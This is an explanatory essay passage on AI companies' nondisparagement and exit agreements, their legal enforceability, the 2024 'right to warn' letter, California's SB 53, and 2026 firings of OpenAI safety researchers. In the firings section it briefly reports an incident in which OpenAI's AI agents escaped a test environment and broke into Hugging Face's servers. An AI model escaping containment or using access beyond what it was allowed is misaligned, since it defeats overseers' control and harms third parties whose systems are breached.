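Piper's claim about the other labs seems right about equity but too broad about nondisparagement agreements. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied a few days later that the company had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity, but had included it by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts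 outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June, two weeks after the Vox report. McCandlish said anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this.

Someone leaving Anthropic risked only the severance pay, so her choice was much easier than Kokotajlo's. But outsiders had similar trouble finding out why former employees of either company were quiet, because some people at Anthropic could reasonably have thought they had to hide what they had signed. By the time McCandlish responded, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their nondisparagement promises altogether. He said only that Anthropic would not enforce its old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

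### Would the terms have held up in court?

No court has ruled on OpenAI's exit terms. The company withdrew the nondisparagement clause within a week of Piper's article, so former employees had little reason to sue over it.

The best argument for someone who refused to sign the exit agreement was that the papers employees signed on joining required only a general release, in the ordinary sense. On this reading, an employee who delivered a plain waiver within 60 days had met her contract's requirements, and OpenAI had no right to cancel anything.

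Someone who had already signed needed a different argument against the agreement. In US contract law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return (called consideration), and paying a debt you already owe doesn't normally count. For example, a landlord who owes a tenant her deposit can't make her promise of a good review binding by agreeing to return it. OpenAI's exit agreement said that employees would keep their vested equity in return for signing. If an employee already owned that equity, OpenAI had given her nothing in return for her silence.

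OpenAI's lawyers could have answered that a contract can give a familiar term an unfamiliar meaning, and that courts usually presume people have read what they signed. If the equity papers had defined a general release as whatever form the company supplied, the employee's first argument would have been much weaker. OpenAI could also have argued that the units were never unconditionally hers, because the requirement to sign something had been there since she joined.

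OpenAI's best defence was probably its discretion over tender offers. If it had no duty to let a former employee sell her units, letting her sell was a new benefit, and it could ask for something in exchange. Its threat to exclude people from sales was therefore easier to defend legally than its threat to cancel their units. Still, many US courts expect a company to use even very wide discretion in good faith, and a judge might not have accepted that using it to silence critics met that standard.

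Mutual agreements would have been even harder to challenge, because OpenAI gave something in return by promising not to disparage the other person, and courts do not usually ask whether the two promises are worth the same. The few people whom OpenAI did not release in 2024 may therefore have the most binding agreements.

The result might also have depended on which state's law applied. Many US companies choose Delaware law for their ownership documents, and judges there tend to hold people to what they signed. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* that a financial firm could withhold deferred payments from former partners who had gone to work for competitors. The court reasoned that the partners had been free to compete and had agreed beforehand to lose the payments if they did. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about criticism. But unlike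 the Cantor agreement, which mentioned competing, the condition OpenAI's new hires had agreed to did not mention criticism.

California, where OpenAI is based, has laws that are friendlier to employees. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code makes a separation agreement unenforceable if it stops someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. This would have protected a former employee who reported harassment, but it would have done little for one who said that OpenAI was taking reckless, legal risks. Most of the criticism people expected from former safety staff was of the second kind. The same section requires employers to give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline, which looked aggressive in the leaked emails, may have only just met that requirement.

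Employees could also have argued that vested equity counts as wages, which California employers may not take back. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court let a bank keep an employee's restricted stock because he had resigned before it vested and so had not earned it. That reasoning helps people whose stock has vested, but a PPU is a more unusual asset than bank stock, and a court might have treated it differently.

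Commentators also pointed to *McLaren Macomb* (372 NLRB No. 58), a February 2023 decision by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over pay and conditions. A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to eleven workers it was laying off. Like OpenAI's exit agreement, the hospital's terms banned workers from disparaging their employer or disclosing the agreement. The board held that merely offering such terms was unlawful, because they could discourage people from helping former colleagues or talking to the board.

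The decision might not have covered people like Leike, who ran a team, because US labour law does not give these rights to supervisors or managers. The law protects talk about working conditions, and a warning that a future AI system could endanger the public may not qualify. The board also overturned two of its own decisions from 2020 to reach this one, and a board with different members could overturn this one too.

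In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms. The allegations were unproven, but if they were right, some of the terms would have been unlawful even if OpenAI had paid employees well to sign.

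Together, these arguments suggest that OpenAI would have struggled to cancel the vested units of a former employee who had offered a plain waiver of claims. Forcing OpenAI to include her in a tender offer would have been harder. Either way, she would have had to argue her case, perhaps before a private arbitrator, with most of her savings at stake.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from the agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter that Kokotajlo helped organise. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

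The letter asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would rule out both of OpenAI's threats, because excluding a former employee from a tender offer hinders the benefit even if she keeps her units.

The signatories' other requests went well beyond the exit terms. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns anonymously with their company's board, regulators and an independent body, and to criticise the company openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

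Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought this last request was a serious mistake. He argued that it would let safety staff disclose secrets, including some that could be dangerous, whenever they judged it right. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought those researchers might go public later. The letter did say that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but the person who wants to publish would often be the one deciding whether that process had failed. Achiam had no such complaint about letting people discuss risks without revealing confidential material, which is roughly what OpenAI's nondisparagement clause had prevented.

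OpenAI told the New York Times that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", but did not adopt the letter's principles in that reply.

### Whistleblower law in 2026

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. California has since partly addressed this with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, a narrower version of what the signatories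 requested in their 2024 letter.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes a similar account of California law from Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, who was commenting on three people OpenAI had just fired. Bullock wrote that existing law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one.

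### The firings at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

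OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

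Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied overstepping their jobs when dealing with outsiders or leaking information for a news story about models that are harder to monitor. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

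OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

Nobody outside OpenAI can judge these accounts properly without knowing which rules the company thinks the three broke. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so Korbak could have followed the usual practice and still broken a written rule. That would support their request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, but it would not show that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, as Balesni believes.

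In 2024 OpenAI had pressured departing employees by putting money they had already earned at risk. The three researchers criticised the company under their own names about a week after it fired them, and their letter mentions no demand for silence or threat to their equity. They worried that their former colleagues might now be afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. Removing the nondisparagement clause could not have fixed that, because current employees could still lose their jobs.

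### The clause at Google DeepMind

A month later the Washington Post reported that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain were bound by a nondisparagement clause with no end date. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left in October over Google's military work and told the BBC that she was, in principle, barred for life from criticising the company. She had decided to ignore the clause. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), her case led British colleagues to check their own contracts, and they found similar terms.

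Dozens of Google employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Staff asked Google to remove it from their contracts. Google answered that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has removed it from contracts for new hires, but it has left existing contracts unchanged. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) argues that promising not to use a clause is not the same as deleting it. This seems right, since later management could decide to enforce it. OpenAI went further in 2024, when it released most of its former staff outright from their nondisparagement obligations.

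Google's terms were milder in other ways. Many employees had to sign the clause to be hired (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*), so they could have read it before they took the job. None of the reports describes Google threatening pay that employees had already earned. But it seems likely that at least some of these contracts date from before May 2024. If so, OpenAI was not the only leading lab asking staff for lifelong silence when Piper said the others had no similar policies.

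British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which can include reporting a danger to health or safety. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press than for those to a regulator, and general criticism of an employer may not qualify. A DeepMind researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast would therefore have to guess whether the law covers her. The Post interviewed two employees, both of whom asked not to be named. One said that if the clause is not enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".
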